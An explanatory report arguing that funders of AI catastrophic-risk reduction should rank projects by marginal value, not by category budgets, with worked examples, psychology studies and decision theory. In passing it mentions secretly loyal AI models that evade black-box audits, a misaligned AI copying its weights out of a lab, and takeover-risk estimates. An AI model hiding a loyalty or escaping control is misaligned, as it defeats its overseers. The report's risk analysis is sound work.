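# Funding AI risk reduction by marginal value instead of by risk category

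## What is a category budget, and why do the labels matter?

Foundations, governments and companies fund work that could lower the chance of a catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI). Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, counts a harm as catastrophic if it involves, for example, several million deaths or a severe disruption of the global political order. The work includes research on how AI systems behave, computer security, and projects well outside computing, such as checks on who orders synthetic DNA. An *intervention* is any concrete project of this kind that a funder could pay for. Funders can't pay for every intervention, so they have to choose.

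A *category budget* is a sum that a funder reserves for one class of risk before comparing projects in different classes. For example, the funder might set aside a third of the money for each of three classes, and only then look for good projects within each. The alternative is to rank all the projects together by how much each would lower the total risk.

Category budgets let a specialist manage each category and ensure that every recognised danger gets some money. But someone has to choose the categories first. A *carving* is a way of dividing a set of risks into labelled categories, and any set of risks can be carved in many ways. If a funder would spend the money differently under another carving, even though the risks and projects were the same, then part of the allocation depends only on how the risks are labelled.

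### Three categories that overlap

This report starts with three categories. *Misalignment* is the danger that an AI system pursues goals its builders or users do not want. *Misuse* is the danger that people deliberately use AI to do harm, for instance to make a pathogen or attack a computer network. *Power concentration* is the danger that AI lets a small group gain more control over everyone else than it could otherwise have won or kept.

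The third category has the least settled boundaries. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of the field, treats power concentration as one of several "systemic" risks, which emerge as AI becomes part of social, economic and political systems, even if no single AI system behaves badly. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the opinions of 272 experts, lists power concentration separately, stressing unequal benefits and growing inequality, and has another entry for competitive races between developers. For a funder concerned with catastrophes, the most important case is the extreme one, in which a group uses AI to seize power outright.

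Real projects rarely fit inside one category. For example, an AI model with a secret loyalty covertly serves the interests of a particular person or group. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), funded by the Future of Life Institute, built such models and found that auditors who studied only their outward behaviour seldom detected the loyalty. A funder could justify paying for better audits from a misalignment, misuse or power concentration budget. The model is misaligned from its users' point of view, because it pursues a goal they don't know about. If someone planted the goal on purpose, that person has misused AI. And the research is motivated by the risk of an AI-assisted coup, which belongs under power concentration.

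Even alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, which seems to belong to a single risk category, may also affect another. An AI that reliably does what its operator wants will also do so for an operator with terrible aims. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) concludes that some influential alignment techniques plausibly make misuse easier, though it concedes that in some plausible scenarios neither danger comes to pass. If that is right, a project can lower the risk of misalignment while raising the risk of misuse, and the manager of the misalignment budget has no reason to count the increase.

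*The AI Risk Spectrum* keeps its categories because they help with explanation, but it says that most real risks will probably combine several of them. Overlapping categories are reasonable in a textbook, but they are harder for a funder to work with, because a funder has to assign a sum of money to each one.

### Other ways to divide the same risks

The risks from AI don't have to be divided into these three categories. Chin surveys more than a dozen published schemes and judges the choice of categories "fairly subjective". One scheme divides the risks from advanced AI into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists four different ones: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The EU's list splits misuse into several categories by weapon and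 has no obvious place for a coup by the owners of a loyal AI.

Chin's own proposal is to describe each risk along seven dimensions:

- intent: whether anyone means to cause the harm;
- competency: whether the AI succeeds at something harmful or fails at something useful;
- entity: whether the danger comes from humans, from AI or from both together;
- polarity: whether it involves one AI agent or the interaction of several;
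- linearity: whether cause leads to effect along a direct path or through feedback and cascades;
- reach: whether the harm stays with those involved or spills over to others;
- order: whether the harm is a direct effect or follows from an earlier one.

Chin applies the scheme to six risks, classifying chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, for example, as intentional, competent, human, single-agent, linear, internalised and first-order. Chin uses these attributes to find suitable safety measures and does not propose allocating money by them. But a funder could turn any of the dimensions into a set of budgets. Intent would give two categories and entity would give three. The seven dimensions together allow 192 combinations. No one would set up 192 budgets, but the scheme doesn't indicate how many to use instead.

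### A worked example

A small example with invented numbers shows the effect of the labels.

A funder has $60m and four projects to choose from: alignment research, screening by companies that make DNA to order so that nobody can buy the ingredients of a dangerous virus, audits for hidden loyalties in AI models, and security for model weights. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up an AI model, so anyone who copies them has the model. Each project can take up to $30m at constant returns, so each additional $10m achieves as much as the one before. The table shows how much risk $10m removes from each project's area, in basis points. A basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point of probability, so removing 18 basis points lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 0.18 percentage points.

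| Project | Misalignment | Misuse | Power concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | 18 | 0 | −3 |
| DNA-synthesis screening | 2 | 14 | 0 |
| Audits for hidden loyalties | 8 | 0 | 12 |
| Security of model weights | 7 | 8 | 7 |

The −3 reflects the tradeoff described above, that better alignment makes seizures of power slightly more likely because it gives a would-be dictator a more dependable tool. Security affects every column because a thief could be a terrorist or someone working for a faction that wants power, and because the same defences make it harder for a misaligned AI to copy itself out of the laboratory.

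Suppose the funder divides the $60m equally among the three categories, so that each has $20m, and spends each category's money on the project that does most for that category. The misalignment money goes to alignment research, the misuse money to screening and the power-concentration money to audits. Counting the effects in all three columns, alignment research removes 2 × (18 − 3) = 30 basis points, screening removes 2 × (2 + 14) = 32 and audits remove 2 × (8 + 12) = 40, for a total of 102.

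Now a colleague proposes merging misuse and power concentration, because both involve people using AI for bad ends. That leaves two categories with $30m each. For the merged category, $10m of screening removes 14 basis points and $10m of audits removes 12, but $10m of security removes 8 + 7 = 15. Security, which was second best for each category separately, is best for the two together, so all the money for screening and audits moves to it and the total rises to 111.

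Another colleague would rather split misuse into biological and cyber attacks. Each $10m spent on screening removes 14 basis points of biological risk and no cyber risk. The same amount spent on security removes 3 basis points of biological risk and 5 of cyber risk. If each of the four categories gets $15m, the biological money goes to screening and the cyber money to security, and the total risk reduction is 109.5 basis points.

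Neither merging nor splitting categories is good in itself. If the funder instead splits misalignment into sudden and gradual loss of control, a distinction in Chin's list of risks, and each project's effect on misalignment divides evenly between the two, alignment research receives the money for both. It gets $30m, screening and audits get $15m each, and the total falls to 99.

| Carving | Where the $60m goes | Basis points removed |
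|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, misuse, power concentration | $20m each to alignment research, screening and audits | 102 |
| Misuse and power concentration merged | $30m each to alignment research and security | 111 |
| Misuse split into biological and cyber | $15m each to all four projects | 109.5 |
| Misalignment split into sudden and gradual | $30m to alignment research, $15m each to screening and audits | 99 |

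The projects and their effects are the same in every row, and all four sets of categories do worse than ranking the projects by total effect would. Even the improvement in the second row is partly luck, because it comes from misalignment, which nobody considered when deciding to merge the other two categories. The merger lowers the protection against those two from 46 basis points to 36, but the reduction in misalignment risk grows from 56 to 75 because alignment research receives another $10m and security also helps there.

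When the funder redraws the categories, this changes both which project wins within a category, as when security overtakes screening and audits, and how much money each risk receives. With *n* categories, each receives 1/*n* of the money. If the funder splits one of them into *k* parts, there are *n* + *k* − 1 categories, and the parts together receive *k*/(*n* + *k* − 1). Misuse had one third of the budget, or $20m. Split into two categories, it has half, or $30m, and the others lose $5m each. Split into ten, it has ten twelfths. Misuse gains this money without any new evidence that it is more dangerous, so an advocate can get more money for a cause just by describing it in finer detail.

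The obvious fix is to give each category a share in proportion to its probability. If misalignment accounts for 50% of the total risk, misuse for 30% and power concentration for 20%, their budgets are $30m, $18m and $12m. Splitting misuse into biological misuse (20%) and cyber misuse (10%) gives them $12m and $6m. The total for misuse is still $18m, because the probabilities of the parts add up to the probability of the whole.

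This corrects the size of the shares, but the choice of project within each category is as sensitive to the labels as before. The $6m for cyber attacks now goes to security instead of screening, and the total moves from 97.8 to 101.4 basis points. The correction also assumes that no catastrophe belongs to two categories. A coup using a secretly loyal AI could appear under both misalignment and power concentration, and a funder who counts it twice will inflate both shares.

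### What people do when they divide money among groups

Experiments suggest that people drift towards equal shares when given a list of categories, even though few funders would defend equal shares as a principle. *Partition dependence* is psychologists' term for the tendency of allocations or judgements to change when the same possibilities are grouped differently. Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005), in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, ran six studies of it with money and consumer choices.

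In the first experiment, graduate students advised on how a university should divide its financial aid among applicants from six bands of family income. One group saw five bands up to $75,000 and a single band above it, while the other saw a single band up to $75,000 and five above it. The instructions said that the bands were arbitrary and that students should feel free to answer 0% or 100%. The first group gave 96% of the aid to families with incomes of $75,000 or less, and the second group gave them 48%, according to *Partition Dependence in Decision Analysis, Resource Allocation, and Consumer Choice* (Fox, Bardolet and Lieb, 2005). Splitting the aid evenly across the bands would have given these families 83% and 17%. Both groups gave them more than that, so the students did take need into account, but the choice of bands still changed the families' share by 48 percentage points.

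*Partition dependence in financial aid distribution to income categories* (Xing, Williams and colleagues, 2020) reports a study of charitable giving that comes closer to the merging of categories in the example above. Participants divided hypothetical donations between one international fund and four local ones. When all five funds appeared in a single list, the international fund received 21% on average. When the four local funds appeared as subdivisions of one "local" heading, it received 55%.

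The effect was smaller when people had a familiar rule to follow. Most participants who were asked to divide an estate among six grandchildren, two from one son and four from another, gave each grandchild the same amount. But 25% of those who first had to divide the money between the two families gave the families equal amounts, compared with 8.5% of those who divided it directly among the grandchildren. Grouping also affected choices of goods. Participants who picked three films from a list of six chose one from every genre in 47% of cases when the list grouped the films by genre, and in 20% when it grouped them by country.

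Unlike these participants, executive MBA students in a study by Bardolet, Fox and Lovallo managed a budget, playing the manager in charge of capital at an imaginary firm. The firm had three divisions: home care, with three regional units; beauty care, with two; and health care, with one. Some students divided the capital among the three divisions and others among the six units, and all had the same information about past results and prospects. The median share for health care was 33% when students divided the capital by division and 20% when they divided it by unit. In a study of retirement savings by Langer and Fox, MBA students allocated money first to two vendors and then to the funds each vendor offered, as in a category budget. Real estate received a median of 38% when it was a vendor's only fund and 20% or 24% when the vendor also offered other funds.

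Something similar may happen inside real companies, which often subsidise weak divisions from strong ones. Economists had blamed conflicts of interest between headquarters and divisions, but *Corporate Capital Allocation* (Bardolet, Fox and Lovallo, 2011) attributed the practice to a more general tendency in how people allocate. Office politics surely plays some part. *Commentary on “The Economics of Capital Allocation in Firms”* reports that half of the finance chiefs whom Hoang and colleagues (2025) studied admit to "corporate socialism". But office politics can't explain what the MBA students did, because they had no colleagues to placate.

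The financial-aid result held up when Xing and colleagues repeated the study with 121 members of an American liberal arts college. They obtained 94.7% and 49.4%, almost the original figures. They then showed another 98 people both sets of income bands side by side and had them pick a set by the last digit of their student number, to make it clear that the bands were arbitrary. The shares were still 93.0% and 51.7%, so knowing that the categories are arbitrary seems to offer little protection against their influence. Peer Community In's *Testing the replicability of diversification bias and partition dependence* (2022) records the approval of a plan for a larger online replication of three of the original studies, along with criticisms from a reviewer, Leonardo Cohen. Cohen suspected that people in the charity study misunderstood the second step, in which they divided the local money by percentages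 that again added up to 100. Such confusion would distort the shares of the local funds but not the international fund's share, which came from the first step.

One of the original results has failed to replicate in adults. Fox, Ratner and Lieb had set out four kinds of sweets in three bowls, two with one kind each and one with two kinds, and reported that people were roughly 50% more likely to pick a kind that had its own bowl. *Partition Dependence in Consumer Choice* (Reichelson, Zax and colleagues, 2018) tested this in three experiments with 300 people and found no such effect in adults, even with closely matched methods. In the last experiment, adults took an average of 2.49 of their five sweets from the two single-kind bowls, compared with the 2.5 expected if the bowls had no effect. *Developmental change in partition dependent resource allocation behavior* (Williams, Zax and colleagues,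 2020) had children and adults share out food tokens among four zoo animals assigned to three boxes. Children favoured the animals with their own box, but adults did not. An even split is easy to see with 12 tokens, but adults also showed no bias with five, which can't be divided evenly among four animals. Physical containers appear to have less influence than headings that look like a classification.

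The effect of grouping may not depend on a preference for spreading money evenly. In *Partitioning Menus to Nudge Single-item Choice*, Tannenbaum, Fox and Goldstein had 299 people choose one charity from a menu of six, so they had nothing to divide between categories. When the menu listed the three animal charities separately and grouped the three environmental charities together, 85.4% chose an animal charity; with the grouping reversed, 52.9% did. In further experiments, the researchers found evidence that people take a separate listing as a sign of what others commonly choose. Someone who inherits a list of risk categories from a predecessor or another funder could easily read it the same way.

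The way options are grouped affects how people judge probabilities as well as how they divide money. FORRT's *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, an entry in a database of replications, reports that a 2025 replication mostly reproduced the effect on probabilities, but in weaker form. The proportional shares described earlier depend on a funder's probability estimates, so grouping can distort them too.

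Professional funders may be less susceptible to this effect than students. Fox, Ratner and Lieb found that it was weaker among people with more experience of the options and among people with stronger preferences. Xing and colleagues expected the same at their university, where the aid policy had drawn protests and more than half of the participants received aid. But the recipients were as sensitive to the income bands as the other participants.

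## How does ranking by marginal value work, and does it remove the dependence on labels?

To rank all projects together instead of setting a budget for each category, a funder needs a score for each project. That score is the project's *marginal value*, which is how much the next sum of money it receives is expected to reduce total risk, weighted by harm. Weighting by harm means that preventing a disaster that would kill a billion people counts for more than preventing one that would kill several million.

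### The formula

The funder starts by listing *scenarios*: mutually exclusive ways the future could go, which together cover every possibility, so that exactly one of them will come true. For each scenario the funder estimates how much harm it would involve, how probable it is if the project goes without the money, and how probable it is if the project gets the money. Then:

value = sum over all scenarios of (probability without the project − probability with it) × harm

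A project's score rises when it makes a harmful scenario less likely and falls when it makes one more likely. Scenarios in which nothing goes badly wrong have a harm of zero, so they add nothing to the sum.

The formula needs two probabilities for each scenario, but an ordinary forecast supplies only one. Someone who learns that an event has a 20% chance still doesn't know whether a given action would change that figure. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) give this as one reason decision-makers have made little use of forecasts, and recommend asking forecasters conditional questions about what would happen under different policies or investments.

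To score the four projects from the earlier example, the funder must first turn the table's overlapping risk categories into separate scenarios. This requires a rule that puts each catastrophe in only one column, for instance by its main cause, and a fourth scenario in which no catastrophe happens. If the numbers already follow such a rule and every catastrophe has a harm of 1, a project's value is the sum of its row.

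| Project | Misalignment + misuse + power concentration | Basis points removed per $10m |
|---|---|---|
| Security of model weights | 7 + 8 + 7 | 22 |
| Audits for hidden loyalties | 8 + 0 + 12 | 20 |
| DNA-synthesis screening | 2 + 14 + 0 | 16 |
| Alignment research | 18 + 0 − 3 | 15 |

Each project can take up to $30m, so the funder gives $30m to security and $30m to audits. That removes 3 × 22 + 3 × 20 = 126 basis points, compared with 111 for the best of the four sets of category budgets.

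Security still scores 22 if the funder splits misuse into biological and cyber attacks (7 + 3 + 5 + 7) or merges misuse with power concentration (7 + 15). The other three scores don't change either, so the funder chooses the same projects and removes 126 basis points of risk however it divides the categories.

The manager of a misalignment budget might dislike the result. With three equal category budgets, the funder removes 56 basis points of misalignment risk, 28 of misuse risk and 18 of power concentration risk. With the ranking, the funder removes 45, 24 and 57. The ranking does worse on misalignment and misuse but removes more risk in total, because both of the chosen projects substantially reduce power concentration risk.

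### Why the carving makes no difference

The example is one case of a general result that follows from the *law of total probability*. Under this law, the probability of a whole is the sum of the probabilities of its parts, if the parts don't overlap. P denotes probabilities without the project, and P′ denotes probabilities with it.

1. Take any scenario S and split it into A and B, which can't both happen and which together cover S. By the law of total probability, P(S) = P(A) + P(B).
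2. The same law applies if the project goes ahead, so P′(S) = P′(A) + P′(B).
3. Subtract the second equation from the first: P(S) − P′(S) = [P(A) − P′(A)] + [P(B) − P′(B)]. The project reduces the probability of S by as much as it reduces the probabilities of A and B put together.
4. If every outcome within S has the same harm, multiply both sides by that harm. A and B now add as much to the project's value as S did before the split.
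5. The other scenarios haven't changed, so neither has the project's total value. Repeating the argument covers splits into more than two parts, and running it backwards covers mergers.
6. Two carvings may cut across each other. One funder might sort catastrophes by whether anyone intended them, and another by whether one AI agent or several took part. Using both distinctions at once gives a finer carving with four cells, and merging cells in different ways gives back the two original carvings. By step 5, each of them gives a project the same value as the finer carving, so they agree with each other.

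If every project keeps its value, the ranking stays the same and so does the allocation. Ranking by marginal value is therefore *carving-invariant*, meaning that it gives the same allocation however the funder divides and labels the same risks.

The proof takes the probabilities, the harms and the list of projects as given. If relabelling changes any of these, the allocation can change too.

Probabilities are the most likely to change with the categories, because partition dependence affects how people estimate them. Suppose a funder puts the chance of a misuse catastrophe at 10%, but says 8% for a biological attack and 5% for a cyber attack when asked about each alone. Those figures break the law of total probability, so step 1 fails and the funder can get different answers depending on how it divides the risks. The proof applies only if the funder first revises the figures so that they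 add up.

The ranking depends on harms as much as on probabilities. If the funder decided that a misuse catastrophe would be twice as bad as the others, screening would score 2 + 28 = 30 and security would score 7 + 16 + 7 = 30. Audits would still score 20, so they would lose their $30m. This change would be reasonable because it would reflect a change in the funder's view about the world. But if the funder thinks misuse is worse only because the word sounds worse than "accident", the label is still affecting the allocation through the harm estimate.

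Ranking also compares only the projects that someone has thought of, so a fifth project that removed 25 basis points per $10m would displace audits only if it were on the list. Adding up separate scores assumes that the projects work independently, which is wrong for projects that work only together.

### Using one average harm for a whole category

Step 4 of the proof requires everything within a scenario to be equally bad. Broad categories rarely meet that condition, and funders who overlook it can make large errors.

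Suppose the chance of a misuse catastrophe is 4%, made up of a 3% chance of a smaller attack with a harm of 1 and a 1% chance of a larger attack with a harm of 9. The average harm of a misuse catastrophe is (3 × 1 + 1 × 9) / 4 = 3. A funder with a single row for misuse might write "4%, harm 3" and use these numbers for every project.

A project that lowers the chance of a smaller attack by one percentage point and has no effect on larger ones has a true value of 1 × 1 = 1, but the funder multiplies the one point by the average harm and gets 3. Another project removes the 1% chance of a larger attack. Its true value is 9, but the funder gets 3 again. The funder therefore rates the two projects equally, although the second is worth nine times as much as the first.

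DNA screening could fit this pattern if it stops amateurs more often than well-equipped groups that can make their own DNA.

The mistake also brings back the dependence on labels. The first project gets its correct value of 1 if a funder lists smaller and larger attacks separately, but 3 if the funder lists them together.

A funder can keep a single row for misuse and still get the right answer, but has to work out the average harm twice, once without the project and once with it. With the first project, there is a 2% chance of a smaller attack and a 1% chance of a larger one, so the total is 3% and the average harm is (2 × 1 + 1 × 9) / 3, or about 3.67. The harm-weighted risk falls from 4 × 3 = 12 to 3 × 3.67 = 11, so the project is worth 1. The average harm rises because the project reduces only the chance of a smaller attack.

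With H for the average harm of a scenario without the project and H′ for the average with it, the formula that works for broad categories is:

value = sum over all scenarios of (P × H − P′ × H′)

The same proof applies here. A scenario's probability times its average harm equals the sum of that product over its parts, so splitting or merging scenarios doesn't change the total.

### Jeffrey, Savage and Joyce

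Philosophers met the same issue when they tried to state a general rule for rational choice. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's theory contains a formula that works for any *partition*, the philosophers' term for a set of mutually exclusive possibilities that cover everything. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* writes it as follows, for an act A and any partition S₁ to Sₙ:

U(A) = U(A and S₁) × Cr(S₁ given A) + … + U(A and Sₙ) × Cr(Sₙ given A)

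U is utility, a measure of how much the person values something's being true. Cr is credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1. If a funder counts harm as negative utility and lets A be the act of paying for a project, the formula gives the expected harm with the project. The funder can then do the same calculation for not paying, and the difference between the two results is the project's marginal value.

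Both factors in each term depend on the act. The credence must, because a risk-reduction project works by changing how likely things are. The textbook illustrates this with a student deciding whether to study for an exam. She reasons that studying is a waste of effort whether she is going to pass or fail, so she shouldn't study. Her mistake is to treat passing as equally likely whether or not she studies. In the book's example, she has a 90% chance of passing if she studies and a 20% chance if she doesn't, and studying has the higher expected utility, 0.1 compared with −0.6.

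An older formula, by the statistician Leonard Savage, uses the same credences whatever the person does. *Decision Theory*, a textbook chapter that compares the two formulas, explains that Savage knew this would go wrong in cases like the student's, so he required people to describe their decisions using states of the world that their acts don't affect. Jeffrey worried that people couldn't always find such states, and a funder would struggle to find them. "Screening would stop an attack if one happened" might qualify, but "an attack happens" doesn't, and funders tend to think about risks in the second way.

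The utility in each term also depends on the act, so the calculation accounts for changes in average harm. U(A and misuse) is the value of a misuse catastrophe if the funder pays for the project, given the mix of large and small attacks that would remain.

Jeffrey's formula gives the same result for every partition. Philosophers call this property *partition invariance*, and it is what makes marginal value carving-invariant. In *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, Joyce (2000) argues that every reasonable theory of rational choice must have it. Joyce explains that Savage's formula is sure to be right only in what decision theorists call a "grand world" decision, where the person describes the outcomes in enough detail to settle everything they care about. In real life people use coarser descriptions, such as "a misuse catastrophe happens", which leaves the number of deaths open. Joyce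 calls partition invariance "not an optional virtue" because a theory that gives correct answers only for complete descriptions can't help someone who has only a coarse one.

Jeffrey's original rule tells people to choose the act they would be most pleased to learn they had chosen, which can go wrong when an act is a sign of something it doesn't cause. For example, governments might start emergency programmes mainly when the danger is already high. Learning that a programme had started would then be bad news, even if the programme made everyone safer. A *causal* decision theory ranks acts only by what they would bring about, so the programme would count as good. Joyce prefers this kind of theory but notes that its usual versions are not partition-invariant, and shows how to repair them by putting probabilities on the supposition that the person performs the act into Jeffrey's formula. A funder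 should read "probability with the project" in this causal sense, and the allocation still doesn't depend on how the risks are divided into categories.

### Diminishing returns

The running example assumes constant returns. Real projects usually have *diminishing returns*, where each further sum achieves less than the last, because the best researchers already have grants and the easiest security holes have been fixed. Suppose instead that each $10m achieves three quarters of what the previous $10m achieved.

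| Basis points removed by | Security | Audits | Screening | Alignment research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First $10m | 22 | 20 | 16 | 15 |
| Second $10m | 16.5 | 15 | 12 | 11.3 |
| Third $10m | 12.4 | 11.3 | 9 | 8.4 |

The funder spends the $60m in steps of $10m, each time picking the largest number still available. Security and audits get $20m each, and screening and alignment research get $10m each, which removes 104.5 basis points of risk in total. The earlier plan of $30m each for security and audits would remove about 97, and three equal category budgets would remove about 89 if each project's effect shrinks by the same proportion in every column.

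All four projects now receive money, although the funder has not reserved any for a category. Diminishing returns give a funder who ranks by marginal value a reason to spread money beyond one or two projects, which is a benefit people often claim for category budgets. How far the money spreads depends on how quickly returns fall, which the funder can try to find out.

When money can be divided into very small units, the rule is to equalise marginal value across funded projects. If the next dollar would remove more risk in one project than the last dollar removes in another, the funder should move a dollar from the second to the first. Once no such move helps, the last dollar removes the same amount of risk in every funded project, and even the first dollar would remove less in any unfunded project.

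Spending by other funders also affects the ranking. If another donor has already given audits $20m, the next $10m removes 11.3 basis points instead of 20. The six best uses of this funder's $60m are then elsewhere, so it gives audits nothing.

The rule can fail when returns rise before they fall. A new laboratory might spend its first $20m on hiring and equipment and achieve nothing, then remove 75 basis points once it has $30m. A funder who compares projects $10m at a time will never fund it. But giving $30m to the laboratory and $30m to the three best uses in the table would remove 133.5 basis points, compared with 104.5 under the rule. Funders who face such start-up costs should compare whole packages of grants.

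### When one catastrophe would follow anyway

Suppose there are two independent risks over the next few decades, one with a 10% chance and one with a 50% chance, and either would end civilisation. The chance of avoiding both is 0.9 × 0.5 = 45%, so the total risk is 55%. If a project reduces the first risk from 10% to 9%, the chance of avoiding both rises to 0.91 × 0.5 = 45.5%, and the total risk falls to 54.5%. The project reduces the first risk by one percentage point but the total by only half a point, because in half of the futures where it prevents the first catastrophe, the second one happens anyway.

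Cutting the larger risk by one percentage point lowers the total risk more than cutting the smaller one by the same amount. Reducing the larger risk from 50% to 49% lowers the total by 0.9 points, since there is only a 10% chance that the other catastrophe makes the effort useless. The managers of two separate budgets would each correctly report a one-point reduction in their own category.

The marginal value formula deals with this *competition* between risks if the scenarios really are mutually exclusive.

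| Scenario | Without the project | With the project |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first catastrophe | 5% | 4.5% |
| Only the second catastrophe | 45% | 45.5% |
| Both | 5% | 4.5% |
| Neither | 45% | 45.5% |

With a harm of 1 in each of the first three scenarios, the value is 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5 percentage points. The negative term comes from futures in which the project prevents the first catastrophe but the second then occurs.

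The discount depends on how harms combine. If each catastrophe would kill several million people and the world would recover, suffering both is about twice as bad as suffering one. Giving the "both" scenario a harm of 2 yields 0.5 − 0.5 + 1 = 1, so the project gets credit for the full point. Competition between risks therefore matters much more when the first catastrophe would leave little for a later one to destroy.

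Progress on one of these final catastrophes also makes work on the other more valuable. If someone cut the second risk from 50% to 20%, lowering the first by one percentage point would reduce the total by 0.8 points instead of 0.5. So a funder who expects others to reduce one risk has a reason to spend more on the remaining ones.

### Estimates across scenarios in AI safety

Analysts of AI strategy have started to compare several possible futures, though they tend to rate whole plans rather than projects a funder could pay for. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, distinguishes five scenarios by how much political will there is to deal with misalignment:

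- Plan A: strong international cooperation allows about ten years of safety work while AI development proceeds slowly;
- Plan B: the US government secures a lead of one to three years and uses it for safety;
- Plan C: the leading AI company spends its own lead of two to nine months on misalignment;
- Plan D: a small team within a company does what it can with limited computing power and little support;
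- Plan E: there is almost no dedicated effort.

Greenblatt's estimates of the risk of an AI takeover range from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E. A project could lower the total risk by making a safer scenario more likely. If a campaign for international cooperation moved one percentage point of probability from Plan E to Plan A, the total risk would fall by 0.01 × (75 − 7) = 0.68 percentage points, or 68 basis points. A project could also make a scenario safer. If a scenario had a 30% chance of happening and a new technique cut its takeover risk from 20% to 19%, the total risk would fall by 30 basis points.

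The figure of 68 basis points is probably too high, for the same reason that average harm is misleading. The 7% is an average over all futures with strong cooperation, and a future that only just reaches cooperation because of a campaign may well be more dangerous than most of them. The estimates also cover only takeover by misaligned AI, so they miss any effect a powerful international body might have on the concentration of power.

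Although Plan E is by far the most dangerous scenario, Greenblatt thinks most effort should go to improving Plans C and D. Marginal value can explain a choice like this, because better safety techniques do little good in a future where hardly anyone would use them. For Plan E, Greenblatt recommends work on political will instead.

A simpler way to compare strategies is to count the conditions each one needs to succeed. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a report in which Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher consider four future scenarios and favour one called "Off Switch and Halt". According to the post, this strategy depends on the fewest conditions and has several ways of succeeding. However, the count depends on how the conditions are labelled. "The United States and China agree" is one condition, while "the United States agrees" and "China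 agrees" are two, even though the probability that both countries agree is the same. Multiplying the probabilities of the conditions, each assuming the earlier ones hold, would avoid this problem.

In *What would actually reduce AI risk*, Todd ranks interventions without numbers. Todd looks for projects that help, or at least do no harm, from many points of view, and then picks those that are most neglected relative to their upside, especially in the most dangerous scenarios. The result is a single list of 11 priorities that covers loss of control, concentration of power and engineered pandemics. It includes security at AI companies, partly because thieves could spread dangerous capabilities and partly because weak security would make it easier for AI agents to escape. Todd therefore counts benefits that would fall under separate category budgets. Todd also warns that every intervention on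 the list could easily make things worse, which in a table of effects would mean more negative entries like the −3 for alignment research.

Sarma and colleagues would probably approve of Todd's reluctance to give figures. They advise planners to spend less time debating precise probabilities and more on scenarios that are plausible, serious and poorly prepared for. They have some reason for this advice, since the median date AI researchers gave for machines outperforming humans at every task moved 13 years closer, to 2047, between two surveys a year apart. But without any probabilities, a planner can't say how much more a likely scenario should count than an unlikely one, and so can't compare two projects that help in different scenarios. Rough probabilities with ranges seem more useful than none.

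### Do causes matter at all?

Many philanthropists choose a cause first and look for projects afterwards. A popular way to choose is to consider a problem's scale, how tractable it is and how neglected it is. In one version of this method the three factors have exact definitions:

- scale: the good done by solving one per cent of the problem;
- tractability: the percentage of the problem solved by a one per cent increase in resources;
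- neglectedness: the percentage increase in resources that comes from one more dollar.

Multiplying them gives the good done by one more dollar, which is the same sort of quantity as marginal value. It is unclear whether a whole cause can have such a number.

Davis argues in *The single-factor trap in philanthropy* that funders who apply these criteria to causes are "sorting at the wrong level". Global health receives billions of dollars a year, but that doesn't show whether a particular health project lacks money. The Against Malaria Foundation is among the best-funded charities that effective-giving donors support, and the charity evaluator GiveWell still recommends giving it more. Tractability also varies within a cause. Some policy changes are achievable now, in particular places and under particular political conditions, but a funder who rejects the whole field as too hard will never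 look at them.

Categories also cause trouble when a promising project fits none of them. According to Davis, the funder can ignore the project, force it into a category where it doesn't belong, or set up a new cause area, which it must then investigate. A foundation with one programme for alignment and another for biosecurity could easily face this problem with audits for hidden loyalties.

Some funders object that causes are too different to compare. Davis replies with an extreme pair: giving brief aesthetic pleasures to the richest people on earth, and preventing lifelong suffering for millions of farmed animals. Almost everyone can say which is better, so comparison across causes must be possible, and a funder who picks one cause has made such a comparison whether or not they wrote down the reasons. This argument is convincing, but it doesn't show that anyone can reliably rank close pairs,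 such as audits at 20 basis points and security at 22.

A more radical argument is that a problem has no cost-effectiveness apart from that of its solutions. A funder can reduce misalignment only by paying people to work on it, and some projects will work better than others. Saying that misalignment deserves money more than misuse does makes sense only as shorthand for saying that the best known projects against misalignment beat the best known projects against misuse. A funder can still reject a whole problem quickly if nothing could solve it, if other people will solve it anyway, or if it is too small to matter, because these judgements apply to all its possible solutions. For the problems that remain, the funder has to look at projects.

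I find no flaw in that as an account of what money buys.

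## Does the ranking still depend on which scenarios are listed?

The proof of carving-invariance takes the funder's probabilities as given. But people estimate those probabilities, and experiments since the 1970s have found that people judge the same event more or less likely depending on what else is on the list. The way scenarios are listed can therefore still affect a ranking by marginal value.

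### Missing branches

A *fault tree* is a diagram of the ways something can go wrong, with a branch for each type of cause. Analysts use fault trees for hazards that are too new to have accident statistics, as nuclear power once was. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, in *Fault Trees* (first published in 1978), tested whether people notice when branches are missing.

*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the average answers from an experiment on why cars fail to start. College students saw a tree of possible causes and estimated how many of every 100 failures each branch caused. The full tree had six named branches and a seventh for "all other problems". Two other groups each saw a tree with three of the named branches removed. The instructions warned everyone that the named branches probably didn't cover all the possibilities. Students who fully allowed for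 the missing causes would have added those causes' whole share to "all other problems".

| Branch | Full tree (93 people) | Without starting system, ignition and mischief (29 people) | Without battery, fuel and engine (26 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | – |
| Starting system | 19.5% | – | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | – |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | – | 34.3% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | – |
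| Mischief | 5.1% | – | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
| Correct figure for "all other problems", given the full-tree answers | 7.8% | 46.8% | 61.1% |

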